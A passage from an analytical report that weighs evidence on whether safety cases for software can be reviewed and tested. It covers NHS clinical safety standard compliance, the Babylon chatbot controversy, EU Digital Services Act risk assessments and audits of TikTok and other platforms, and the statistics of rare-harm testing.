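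Work under either standard produces a clinical safety case report. In *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues describe the report as a summary of the argument and evidence for the product's safety. A hazard log supports the report by tracking each hazard from discovery to mitigation and monitoring. Concentric Health has published its *Clinical safety case report* for an app that records patients' consent to treatment. The company sorts the app's hazards into risk categories and notes that two of them arise only in certain deployments.

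A clinical safety officer must carry out the assessment. The officer must be a registered health or care professional with training in digital safety, though Oskrochi and colleagues put the typical training at only 9 to 12 hours, much of it through online modules.

Usually nobody outside the organisation checks its safety case. Each organisation is responsible for its own compliance, and no central body monitors it. Products in a buying catalogue for GPs and other primary care services are an exception. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* (2026) requires the suppliers of these products to submit their plan, hazard log and safety case report. A group at NHS England, the body that runs the health service, reviews these documents before it authorises the product's release, and may also ask to watch the product in use.

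The NHS tells developers that they can't put a product on the market if it fails DCB0129, but the legal duty is weaker. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which date from 2018. A stronger duty to comply came into force in July 2025, and a further change in February 2026 allowed it to cover IT suppliers, but NHS England expects to use these powers only when it revises the standards.

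### What the organisations had on file

In February and March 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Most were trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and the rest were integrated care boards, which plan services for an area. In total, 204 organisations replied, and 178 of them gave a figure for how much software they used. Those figures add up to 14,747 deployments. A product that 50 hospitals use counts as 50 deployments.

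Only 147 organisations gave enough information to work out how much of their software had both safety cases. In the median organisation, 25.6 percent did. Across all 9,292 of their deployments the share was 17.3 percent, which suggests that organisations with more software tended to do worse. About 70 percent of deployments had no documented safety case of either kind:

| Type of organisation | Both cases | Maker's only | Deployer's only | Neither |
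|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and other provider trusts | 16.7% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 71.3% |
| Ambulance trusts | 30.8% | 11.5% | 3.8% | 53.8% |
| Integrated care boards | 39.8% | 35.5% | 2.0% | 15.6% |
| All | 17.3% | 8.7% | 4.6% | 70.1% |

The rows don't add up to 100 percent because slightly different sets of organisations supplied each figure.

Thirteen organisations, including a trust with 50 products, reported having both safety cases for everything they used. Sixteen reported having none. Oskrochi and colleagues estimate that more than 10,000 of the deployments they counted have no documented safety case. Their estimate assumes that organisations that couldn't answer have safety cases as often as those that could, but they may have them less often.

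The count is unreliable because organisations disagreed about which software the standards cover. One trust listed 1,115 deployments, while others listed three. One organisation said only its "five core EPR [electronic patient record] systems" were in scope. If every organisation had used the full definition, the gap would probably be wider.

About three-quarters of deployments had no maker's safety case on file, but some of the missing cases may exist. One organisation said it doesn't ask for them when it buys software, because "suppliers should provide this by default", and doesn't record them either, so its suppliers may have written good ones that nobody there has read. Other organisations asked for them and got nothing. The study therefore can't show how many makers comply, which is the figure that matters most for the practice argument.

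The study also counts documents without assessing their quality. Oskrochi and colleagues acknowledge that some safety cases are barely altered templates, some are out of date, and some were taken from another organisation without being adapted. The organisations supplied the figures themselves, and the figures don't separate machine learning from other software. Two of the four authors sell clinical safety services and would benefit if hospitals took the standards more seriously, but the organisations had little reason to exaggerate their own failure to comply.

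### Too many systems for one safety officer

The same researchers returned to the replies in *Unfit for the future?*, which came out in August 2026. According to BMJ Group, its publisher, they identified four causes of poor compliance that make one another worse:

- People don't understand the standards.
- Organisations lack basic governance, such as a central register of their software.
- The process for assessing products doesn't work well.
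- Organisations treat the safety officer's job as an extra duty for someone with another role.

The researchers also point out that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance. They want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care providers, to do both.

Their evidence for the fourth cause is the most concrete. Trusts reported an average of 1.3 full-time safety officers, and integrated care boards reported 0.4. The average trust in the 2025 study had 107 deployments, or about 82 for each full-time officer. With 220 working days in a year, that leaves

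220 ÷ 82 = 2.7 days

per system per year, for the original assessment and every later update. The real figure is probably lower, since many officers fit the work around other duties. At 11 organisations the role belonged to a senior leader such as the chief nurse, who has plenty of authority but little time.

The evidence for the other causes comes from comments that organisations added to their replies. The researchers didn't interview anyone to ask what the comments meant, and they didn't test whether fixing any of the four causes would raise compliance. A few organisations refused to answer because they said the information concerned health and safety or the prevention of crime. The researchers took this as a sign that those organisations didn't know what clinical safety meant. In a 2024 survey described in Digital Health's *Digital clinical safety in the UK*, safety officers also reported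 too little capacity and weak support from senior leaders, though they have an interest in saying so.

Old software accounts for some of the gap. One organisation began its safety work only in 2022 and applied it to new systems and upgrades. A council of safety officers has argued that systems that have run for many years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that trouble can go unnoticed. They cite an error in one supplier's version of QRISK2, a patient risk calculator, that affected up to 270,000 people over seven years.

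NHS England is more positive about the standards, crediting them with "a mature digital clinical safety ecosystem" and thousands of trained safety officers. Both descriptions could be true, because the NHS may have trained thousands of people without giving most of them time to do the work.

### Telling a good case from a bad one

The current standards don't define a good safety case or provide for anyone to audit one, so a hospital can satisfy them with very little thought. Concentric Health offers its customers a fill-in template for the hospital's own case, the *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*. It includes a ready-written statement that the hospital keeps a log of safety incidents and has procedures for recording them, with a blank for the hospital's name. Paper safety can start this way without anyone meaning to deceive, because a busy safety officer might fill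 in the blank without checking that the procedures exist, and the report would look the same as one from an officer who had checked.

The template also includes instructions for the hospital to consider local factors and keep its own hazard log, and it saves work that hundreds of hospitals would otherwise repeat. But a reviewer can't tell from the finished report alone how much thought went into it. To find out, the reviewer would have to look at the hazard log and perhaps visit the ward.

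Two of the researchers, Oskrochi and Grimes, have since published a tool for grading safety cases under both standards, *What good looks like in clinical safety* (2026). A search in December 2026 found no published grades from it. Such grades would show how many existing cases are any good. To test the premise properly, several reviewers would also have to grade the same cases independently, because a score means little if it depends on who gives it, a problem the assessors of the Norwegian marketplace's recommender had.

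Writing a good case is difficult too. THIS Institute's *What can safety cases offer for patient safety*, a study of safety cases for patient care rather than software, found that clinical teams often struggled with the techniques for analysing risk.

### The doctor who tested Babylon's chatbot

Babylon Health's symptom checker was a chatbot that asked patients about their symptoms and advised them what to do. The company said that people had used it millions of times. Its users included patients of GP at Hand, an NHS practice that worked mainly online. Outsiders challenged its safety, and this is the best-known such challenge to a chatbot used by NHS patients.

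*Can you trust AI symptom checkers* (2019), by the consumer group Which?, reported that Babylon's chatbot attributed a tester's flu-like symptoms to flu without checking further. Given more symptoms, it suggested meningitis but told the user to seek medical advice within six hours. The group's experts thought this was too long to wait, while Babylon maintained that it was appropriate, so the two disagreed about whether even this one answer was an error.

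David Watkins, a consultant oncologist, went much further, posting videos of the chatbot's apparent mistakes on Twitter under a pseudonym. He told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that the medicines regulator had replied to his concerns in 2019 but that he didn't think it was doing enough. In one complaint, about heart attacks, the chatbot reportedly told a man to seek immediate care but told a woman with identical symptoms that she might be having a panic attack. Keith Grimes, then Babylon's clinical innovation director, responded for the company, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health fires back at critic @DrMurphy11*. Grimes later co-wrote the 2025 compliance study.

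Babylon called Watkins a troll, as Digital Health's *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as ‘troll’* (2020) reported. The company also published its own count, in which Watkins had run about 2,400 tests and raised concerns about 100. A panel of clinicians reviewed those 100, and Babylon corrected 20 errors. According to MedCity News, Babylon didn't confirm which errors it had fixed, but said that the NHS had validated its technology as safe and that no patients had reported harm.

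Watkins found 20 errors in 2,400 tests, or 1 in 120. The chatbot's error rate in ordinary use would have been lower, because he was looking for failures. But his tests succeeded as a search for defeaters. One doctor outside the company found 20 faults in a product it was already describing as validated, and the company accepted them.

In December 2020 two senior officials at the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency wrote to Watkins about the agency's concerns over the chatbot, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Regulator reveals ‘concerns’ over Babylon’s ‘chatbot’*. Watkins had by then been raising the problem for more than three years.

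All of these critics tested the product. A search in December 2026 found no public account of anyone examining Babylon's safety case and challenging its argument, so we can't tell from this episode whether the case was poor or whether a good reviewer would have caught the faults. NHS validation didn't settle whether the product was safe, and an outsider had to find the errors slowly, by typing in symptoms.

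### Note-taking tools that arrived before their paperwork

A more recent test is AI note-taking tools, which transcribe a consultation and draft the clinical notes, much as similar products do for office meetings. In June 2025 NHS England warned health organisations that companies were marketing non-compliant versions and told them not to use these. According to a summary by SSLMCs, which represents GPs, the warning also reminded organisations to complete their own safety assessment under DCB0160 before using a tool.

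The warning showed how few people knew the rules. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) write in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that many clinicians were unaware of their legal obligations when they used digital tools. So some firms brought machine learning products to market without meeting the standards, and some customers didn't know to ask about them. Nobody has published a count of these firms or customers.

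In 2026 the Health Services Safety Investigations Body opened an inquiry into ambient voice tools in hospitals. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) quotes the body's finding that adoption is speeding up "while the safety implications are not fully understood". The inquiry hasn't shown that the tools have harmed anyone.

### Firms under no such duty

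NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025 with software makers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory, and participants thought voluntary compliance would not be enough. The study's figures support them, since hospitals have no documents for most of their software even though they are under a duty, which nobody enforces, to have them. Companies with no such duty will probably write even fewer safety cases.

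A trust is only roughly comparable to the company behind the invented video app. The trust has to write around 100 safety cases for other companies' products with roughly one member of staff. The company would need one, for its own product, and could afford to hire people to write it. It is more like a software maker under DCB0129, but there is less evidence about such makers. Judging by the note-taking tools, some will skip the work even when their customers are supposed to insist on it.

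Consumer companies also lack customers like hospitals, which can refuse to buy software until they see its safety case. A teenager who downloads a video app will not ask for one. Someone else, perhaps an app store or a regulator, would have to ask and have the power to keep the product off the market. The NHS's primary care catalogue already works this way. Neither compliance study covered primary care, so there are no figures on whether suppliers write better cases when they know someone will read them.

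A full NHS safety case might be too much for a playlist or a recipe search. In a consultation that closed in September 2026, NHS England asked whether lower-risk products should have to meet fewer requirements and whether its guidance should extend to AI. If it adopts both ideas, it will have to decide what the smallest useful safety case for a low-risk AI product contains, and makers of ordinary consumer ML could copy the answer.

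## Risk assessments and audits of recommenders under the EU's Digital Services Act

The NHS tells software makers to write safety cases, but mostly doesn't check them. The European Union is stricter with the largest consumer platforms. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the companies that run them to assess the risks of their own services, hire an auditor and publish the results. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine violators up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

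The risk assessments and audit reports required by the Act closely resemble assurance cases, but they aren't assurance cases because the Act doesn't require an argument that the product is acceptably safe. They cover the recommenders of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, so they provide unusually direct evidence on how well reviewers can judge safety documents for consumer machine learning.

### The yearly cycle

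The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) set out the steps in *Doing Audits Right?*:

1. Under Article 34, the platform assesses the "systemic risks" of its service. These concern illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, and health and wellbeing, including that of minors. The platform has to consider how its recommender affects them.
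2. Under Article 35, it takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks.
3. Under Article 37, an independent firm audits its compliance. If the firm finds a shortcoming, the platform has to respond and report what it did.
4. Under Article 42, the platform publishes the assessment and the audit, but may redact sensitive information.

A separate regulation requires auditors to reach a "reasonable level of assurance", justify their samples, report any reasonable doubts and use a materiality threshold. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) explains this threshold as the point beyond which a platform's errors would affect the auditor's conclusions. An audit that followed these rules closely would contain a threshold and a list of doubts, as a good safety case does.

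Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first risk assessments and audits in late 2024, whereas NHS organisations had no safety case on file for most of their software. The platforms and search engines probably complied partly because the possible fines are large and because there are few enough companies for one regulator to watch.

### TikTok's feed as claim, reasoning and evidence

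*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) analyses how TikTok's 2025 risk assessment treats its main feed, "For You". TikTok uses the term "Concentrated Content" for similar videos that follow its rules but may harm someone who watches them repeatedly. The company acknowledges that recommendations based on past behaviour may narrow what a user sees. This is almost the same hazard as the runs of self-harm videos in the invented video app.

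Rewritten in the same form as the kettle's safety case, TikTok's treatment of the subject looks like this:

- After TikTok's safety measures, the risk from online engagement is Medium.
- Without them it would be Medium-High, because harm is likely and its severity is Medium-High. The main measure against repetition is a set of "dispersion" models, which avoid recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes.
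- TikTok removed videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, and people used its safety tools.

Some parts of a safety case are there, and others are missing:

| Part of a safety case | In TikTok's 2025 report | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The remaining risk is Medium | What "Medium" means, and why it is acceptable |
| Context | Users with a declared age of 13 to 17, and adults | Separate ratings for the two groups |
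| Hazard | Repeated exposure to similar videos | How often the feed causes it |
| Threshold | TikTok "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information" | How much repetition is too much |
| Evidence | Removals and use of tools | Any measurement of repetition |
| Doubts | A general admission that repetition may cause harm | Reasons the evidence could mislead, with answers |

The argument's biggest weakness is how it links the evidence to the claim. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok permits, but the removal figures count videos that it forbids, so, as Isola points out, they can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. This is an undercutting defeater, and it would remain even if TikTok removed every forbidden video within seconds.

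The removal figures are also weak evidence about forbidden videos. In *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation, objects that TikTok doesn't estimate how many of these videos it missed. A platform that removes 900,000 harmful videos has caught 99 percent of them if it missed 10,000, but 9 percent if it missed 9 million. TikTok calls its rate of proactive removals "a positive indicator" that its moderation works on ten pages of its report.

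TikTok's risk ratings are too broad. It gives one set of ratings, for adults and minors together, to a category that includes long sessions, repeated exposure, social comparison and dangerous challenges. An overall rating of Medium could hide a severe risk to a few 14-year-olds.

TikTok could have made a falsifiable claim, for example that fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions by users with a declared age of 13 to 17 contain more than ten videos in a row on a theme the dispersion models cover. The rate and the number of videos are invented. To support the claim, TikTok would need people to label a sample of real sessions, preferably some with dispersion on and some with it off. It may already have data for that comparison, because it reportedly withheld such measures from a control group of about 10 percent of users.

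The risk assessment also needed to address existing doubts, but ECNL found that platforms had not responded to outside research such as Amnesty's work on how TikTok's feed affects children. TikTok states elsewhere that its automated moderation is over 98 percent accurate, yet in the first half of 2025 it reinstated about 1.3 million of the roughly 3 million items that users complained about. Both figures could be right, because people mostly appeal against decisions they think are mistakes. A safety case would need to include an explanation of this discrepancy, and ECNL found no serious discussion of it in the risk assessment.

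### Three years of reports

Other platforms' reports have similar gaps. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed the first round in *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025). It welcomed large platforms' first public assessments of such risks, but found that the platforms concentrated on what users post instead of how the product works, and gave few metrics. YouTube considered whether its features could lead to behavioural addiction in children and listed tools for limiting screen time, but didn't say whether the tools reduced the risk.

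ECNL's review covers the risk assessments from 2023 to 2025 for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. It concludes that the later reports were better organised and easier to read, but their content had not meaningfully improved. The platforms still didn't explain what level of risk they considered acceptable or which measurements led to each rating. X, for example, sorts risks into three tiers without giving the criteria for each.

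X gives one accuracy figure, for a label that restricts how widely a post can spread. Users appealed about 2 percent of these labels, and X reversed about 1 percent of the labels they appealed, which it took to mean that the labels were about 99 percent accurate. For every 10,000 labels, that is 200 appeals and two reversals. The figure is weak evidence of whether the 9,800 labels that nobody appealed were right, and it doesn't cover posts that should have had a label and didn't.

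ECNL focused on fundamental rights, so it could have missed progress on children's safety. Still, Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy reached a similar conclusion about elections and public debate in *From First to Second Iteration*, finding no substantive change between the first two sets of reports.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. This gives reviewers a common standard they lacked before, but not necessarily better evidence, because a company can match its procedures to the guidelines without measuring what children see. Some of the 2026 reports had not yet appeared on 1 December.

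Companies often have better evidence than they publish. In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) compared the 2025 assessments by TikTok and Meta with internal documents from American lawsuits. The documents showed that fewer than 2 percent of minors used many of the safety tools. Meta had correctly predicted that 99 percent of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. TikTok's leaders had initially required that new screen-time tools reduce usage by no more than 5 percent. A reader who knew these figures would have much less confidence in a risk rating that relied on such tools.

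Much of this material comes from lawsuits against the companies, and the plaintiffs have reason to choose the most damaging documents. But the figures are the companies' own, and are the kind of evidence a safety case would need.

### Auditors who gave no opinion on the algorithms

Outside groups mostly see what a platform chooses to publish. Auditors have a legal right to all relevant data, so they should be able to examine a platform more thoroughly. Holznagel (2025) reviewed most of the first round of audits in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and found that auditors often didn't try to do so. KPMG, which audited TikTok, skipped the articles on assessing and reducing systemic risks, which are the ones that concern the feed.

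EY left a similar gap in its audit of Facebook, saying it couldn't reach a conclusion because the Commission was investigating the platform and might have contrary evidence. Holznagel replies that the Act contains no such exception, and that an audit matters most where a regulator already suspects a problem. FTI Consulting faced the same situation when it audited X, but still reported that it had seen no evidence that X's risk assessments were "robust and effective".

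The audits by EY, KPMG and Deloitte also include a general disclaimer. In its audit of YouTube, EY declines to give any opinion or assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". EY did inspect the criteria and thresholds that YouTube used to score each risk, but Holznagel couldn't tell whether EY had questioned them.

The auditors' training is part of the problem. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) studied the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed a general assurance standard whose techniques come from financial auditing. Under it, auditors inspect documents, watch procedures, interview staff, ask third parties for confirmation and repeat some of the company's own checks. These techniques suit an accounting system that works the same way from day to day, but they suit a recommender less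 well because it changes with its users.

Relying on a platform's description of its own system is also risky. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 percent of the videos it showed them. An auditor who checked only that every video came with an explanation would have missed that these explanations were false.

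They propose that auditors create simulated users and record what the feed shows those users, much as the charity did with the invented video app. Their study covered rules on transparency, advertising and minors but not the assessment of systemic risks, so it supports Holznagel's criticism only indirectly.

The Act requires platforms to let users change how a recommender works. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared how auditors checked this simple rule, and their methods differed. YouTube's auditor looked at recommendations before and after someone changed the settings. Facebook's auditor appears to have worked mainly from documents, so a pass for Facebook doesn't mean the same thing as a pass for YouTube. X's auditor had to abandon its planned tests for lack of resources.

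### What the platforms and auditors can say in reply

The companies have some good excuses. The Act names categories of systemic risk but doesn't specify how much of any risk is too much. It also sets no specific standard of evidence, so the Commission decides case by case. Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues describe the method for assessing risks to fundamental rights as underspecified, and note that there is no case law yet. If an auditor set a threshold, a court might later reject it.

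EY and Meta agreed that Meta would interpret the law and EY would check compliance with that interpretation. This protects the auditor, but it lets Meta define the standard it is audited against. Judging by the first round, the campaigners who complained in 2023 that each platform could choose its own metrics were largely right.

Some variation is reasonable in a new system. Chapman thinks it lets people discover which approaches work, and Solarova and colleagues warn that too much standardisation could produce rules too rigid to suit different platforms. The Knight-Georgetown Institute criticises the reports but accepts that platforms would struggle to establish comparable measures on their own, and it wants the Commission to give clearer guidance.

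Confidentiality is another possible excuse for a missing threshold. TikTok's audit redacts even its definition of "directly and easily accessible". A threshold left out of the published report may appear in a private version, so outside reviewers can't conclude that the company never set one. But a limit on repetition would be an odd thing to keep secret, because anyone with a phone could estimate it given enough time.

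### Where the Commission has disagreed

The Commission can demand the private documents, and it has challenged several companies over what it found. The cases that concern a recommender or the design around it are:

| Service | The Commission's objection | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, February 2026 | Poor assessment of addictive features such as infinite scroll and the personalised feed | Preliminary finding |
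| TikTok, November 2026 | Poor assessment and control of "rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding |
| Facebook and Instagram | Addictive features, including the personalised feed | Preliminary finding |
| Temu | A generic risk assessment that didn't examine whether its own recommender promoted illegal products | €200 million fine |

The last two come from Sarah K (2026), *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an overview by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The case of Temu, a shopping site, is the clearest precedent for the practice argument. The Commission punished Temu partly because its risk assessment relied on general information about e-commerce. By contrast, an NHS hospital is unlikely to be punished for filing a barely altered template.

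A TikTok spokesperson called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). An EU official told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that there were "really serious shortcomings" in several of TikTok's risk assessments.

The November finding concerns the same hazard as TikTok's "Concentrated Content". The European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image can harm users' mental health. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. The investigators focused on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules.

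They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. If they are right, TikTok's Medium rating depends on safety measures that don't work as assumed. The Commission wants TikTok to recommend videos based on what users explicitly ask for, and less on signals such as how long they watch.

TikTok can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision, but it may have trouble checking the tests because officials keep their methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. The law firm Slaughter and May has asked what the Commission had to prove in the February case before it could require a platform to change its design, and the same question applies here. One official spoke of chains of "hundreds or even thousands" of similar videos, which gives TikTok little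 idea whether 20 would be acceptable.

The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights group, counted five preliminary findings against TikTok in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) and noted that none had yet led to far-reaching consequences.

### How well reviewers can judge these documents

Reviewers seem good at noticing when part of an argument is missing. In May 2025 the Knight-Georgetown Institute pointed out that neither TikTok's first assessment nor its audit considered whether the app's screen-time tools worked. Nine months later the Commission criticised TikTok's measures against compulsive use. The critics also agree that metrics are lacking, but they read and cite one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

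Auditors have also made firm judgments when the question was clear. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors in 2026, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. According to Scott and Jahangir, FTI rejected that argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. But it is much easier for an auditor to see whether a site checks ages than to tell whether a feed's remaining risk is Medium.

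To challenge TikTok's account of its feed, the Commission needed internal documents, outside experts and test systems that officials said took two and a half years to develop. Even these might not be enough to confirm a good safety case, because a reviewer needs much more data to confirm a good claim than to refute a bad one. If the 20,000 videos came from sessions of 100 videos each, they would amount to 200 sessions, which is plenty to expose a common problem. But confirming a limit of 1 harmful session in 100,000 would take about 300,000 sessions with no harmful ones, as with the invented chatbot, or 30 million videos.

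It is also unclear whether two reviewers would reach the same verdict. FTI found many more problems at X than the larger firms found elsewhere, but Holznagel acknowledges that X may comply less than other platforms. To separate the auditor's effect from the platform's, two firms would have to audit the same service in the same year without seeing each other's work, but none of these studies includes such a comparison. On the present evidence, reviewers can recognise a document that doesn't support its claim, but nobody has shown that they can reliably tell a sound argument from one that only looks sound.

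## Whether use of a product shows its safety argument was right

If reviewers can't reliably tell a sound safety argument from one that only looks sound, a company could test the argument by releasing the product. The practice argument's fourth premise is that this works for everyday products, because so many people use them that their makers soon learn whether a safety case was wrong. Someone who writes a frontier safety case about a catastrophe may learn this too late or never. The premise holds for harms that are fairly common, appear quickly and affect something the company measures. Many of the harms people worry about from feeds and chatbots don't meet all three conditions.

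### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a fraction *p* of sessions are harmful, and that a company checks *n* independent sessions and finds no harm in any of them. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, the highest rate compatible with it is the one that makes a clean record only 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

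p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The kettle's figure of one failure in about 170 dry boils comes from this rule, since 3/500 is 1/167.

The company behind the invented video app needs 300,000 sessions without a run of five self-harm videos to support its limit of 1 session in 100,000, assuming its classifier detects every harmful session. If the classifier detects only 60 percent of them, a record of n sessions with no detected harm limits the rate of detected harm, 0.6p, to 3/n. The true rate, p, could be as high as 5/n, so the company needs 500,000 sessions. If the classifier detects only 8 percent, as in the pessimistic version of the example, the company needs about 3.75 million.

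An app with 20 million teenage sessions a day gets 300,000 sessions in 22 minutes. But if each session has 100 videos and a person takes five seconds to label each one, labeling all the videos would take about 41,700 hours, or a year's work for 21 people.

A safe product can also fail the test by bad luck. After its repairs, the app's true rate of bad sessions was about 1 in 630,000 on the pessimistic estimate, or about a sixth of the limit. At that rate, the chance that 300,000 sessions would all be clean is only 62 percent. If one bad session turned up, the company would need about 474,000 sessions in total, with no other bad ones, to support the same claim. It should choose the sample size in advance, because a company that keeps sampling until it passes has less than 95 percent confidence in the result.

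The rule of three also assumes that sessions are independent. If all 300,000 come from the same 22 minutes on a Tuesday morning, they are poor evidence about Saturday nights. Repeat users cause a bigger problem. Suppose 10,000 teenagers have 30 sessions each. A personalised feed may give one teenager many bad sessions and another none. In the extreme case, where all of a teenager's sessions are bad or none are, the company effectively has only 10,000 observations, and its upper bound rises 30-fold to 3/10,000.

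The company could instead sample one session from each of 300,000 teenagers. But then a teenager who opens the app 20 times a day counts no more than one who opens it once, and the heaviest users may be at greatest risk.

### What one in a billion would take

A limit of 1 in a billion needs 3 billion clean sessions. The video app would take 150 days to collect them, or 250 days if it detected only 60 percent of the harm. It retrains its model every night, so the sessions would come from at least 150 different models. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 session in 10,000 would also flag 300,000 harmless ones, which people would have to check.

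If the true rate is exactly at the limit, the company should expect three harmful events while it gathers the 3/p sessions it needs, however low the limit is. Some people would accept that if each event were a run of upsetting videos, but nobody would accept three catastrophes. The illustrative objective in Buhl and colleagues is a chance below 1 in 10 million per year, so confirming it directly would take 30 million years without an event.

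One way to reduce the amount of testing needed is to extrapolate from smaller tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a given query will make a model misbehave, even if that query hasn't done so yet. This probability is tiny for most queries, but the highest probability among them tends to grow as the number of queries grows. They found that if Q(n) is the probability for the worst query in about *n*, then −log Q(n) follows a power law in *n*.

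For example, suppose the worst query in 100 produces dangerous instructions one time in a million, and the worst in 1,000 does so one time in 10,000. The power of ten in these odds has fallen by a third, from six to four. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 will produce dangerous instructions about one time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one time in 60. A company could therefore predict a serious problem from a test in which nothing went wrong.

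Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings for this task, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time. It fits its line to only the ten worst queries, so the result depends on which queries happen to be in the test. It also assumes that the test queries resemble those of real users, which was also the weak point of the Singapore road-safety test.

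### Comparing versions on live users

Companies that run feeds usually compare versions of the recommender with A/B tests rather than waiting for a clean record. They randomly divide users into groups, give each group a different version, and average each group's behaviour after a trial period. Because users are assigned at random, a clear difference between large groups is probably due to the recommender.

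A typical large platform monitors dozens or hundreds of metrics, according to *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to the dissemination of illegal and harmful content* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023). If a new version pushes one of them past a preset threshold, staff may have to review the change before release. Such a threshold could serve directly as a claim in a safety case.

Outsiders have much weaker methods. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) covers them in a review for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international body. An A/B test avoids all of their main problems: volunteers may differ from other users, simulated users don't behave like real people, and surveys of whole populations can't separate the feed's effect from everything else in people's lives.

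An experiment that compares two versions of a product can detect a small change in average use and still miss a doubling of a rare harm. Suppose the video app tests each version on a million sessions, and that session length has a mean and a standard deviation of 30 minutes. The random error in the difference between the two averages is about 2.5 seconds. The usual standard for detecting a difference is about twice the random error, so the company could barely detect a 0.3 percent change in watch time, which is 5.4 seconds. If the new version doubles the rate of bad sessions from 1 to 2 in 100,000, the company should expect 10 bad sessions in one group and 20 in the other. The random error in that difference is √(10 + 20), or about 5.5, so a difference of 10 falls just short of the standard.

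Platforms' metrics for harm are also limited. YouTube estimates its "violative view rate", the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos, by having people label a random sample. Howard and colleagues point out that this rate doesn't measure severity, so a few views of child abuse material would barely affect it. It also leaves out permitted videos that do harm through repetition. User reports are another source, but they arrive after people have seen the material.

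### Slow harm, friends and engagement

A two-week test can't detect harm that takes three months to appear. One remedy is to keep some users on the old version for years. Twitter did this when it introduced a personalised feed in 2016, keeping about 1 percent of its users, more than 11 million people, on a chronological one. A later study compared them with 46 million users of the personalised feed and found that the recommender amplified political posts in every country studied, often more than doubling how many people saw them. The study measured only what users saw, but researchers could in principle have used the same groups to study users' welfare.

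Long experiments raise an ethical problem when the company suspects that one version is harmful. If TikTok's measures against repetition protect teenagers, the 10 percent of users who reportedly went without them were worse off for the sake of the comparison. Where an experiment would be unethical, Howard and colleagues suggest that a company look for patterns in data it already has, although such patterns are weaker evidence of causation.

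Users in different groups also affect one another. Suppose the new version adds 10 bad sessions per 100,000 among the people who have it. They also forward more self-harm videos to their friends, which would add another 8 per 100,000 if everyone had the new version. In a test where half of everyone's friends have it, forwarding adds 4 per 100,000 to each group, so the measured difference is still 10, but a full release would add 18. Knott and colleagues consider this a relatively minor problem with known remedies. One is to give whole clusters of friends the same version, but this leaves fewer independent groups to compare, which makes rare harm even harder to detect.

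The most serious weakness is what companies choose to measure. They use A/B tests mainly to find the version that keeps people on the platform longest, because that time earns advertising money. Some also measure satisfaction. Companies can't tell from a rise in use alone whether the product is better or people find it harder to stop using.

### Borrowing the companies' own experiments

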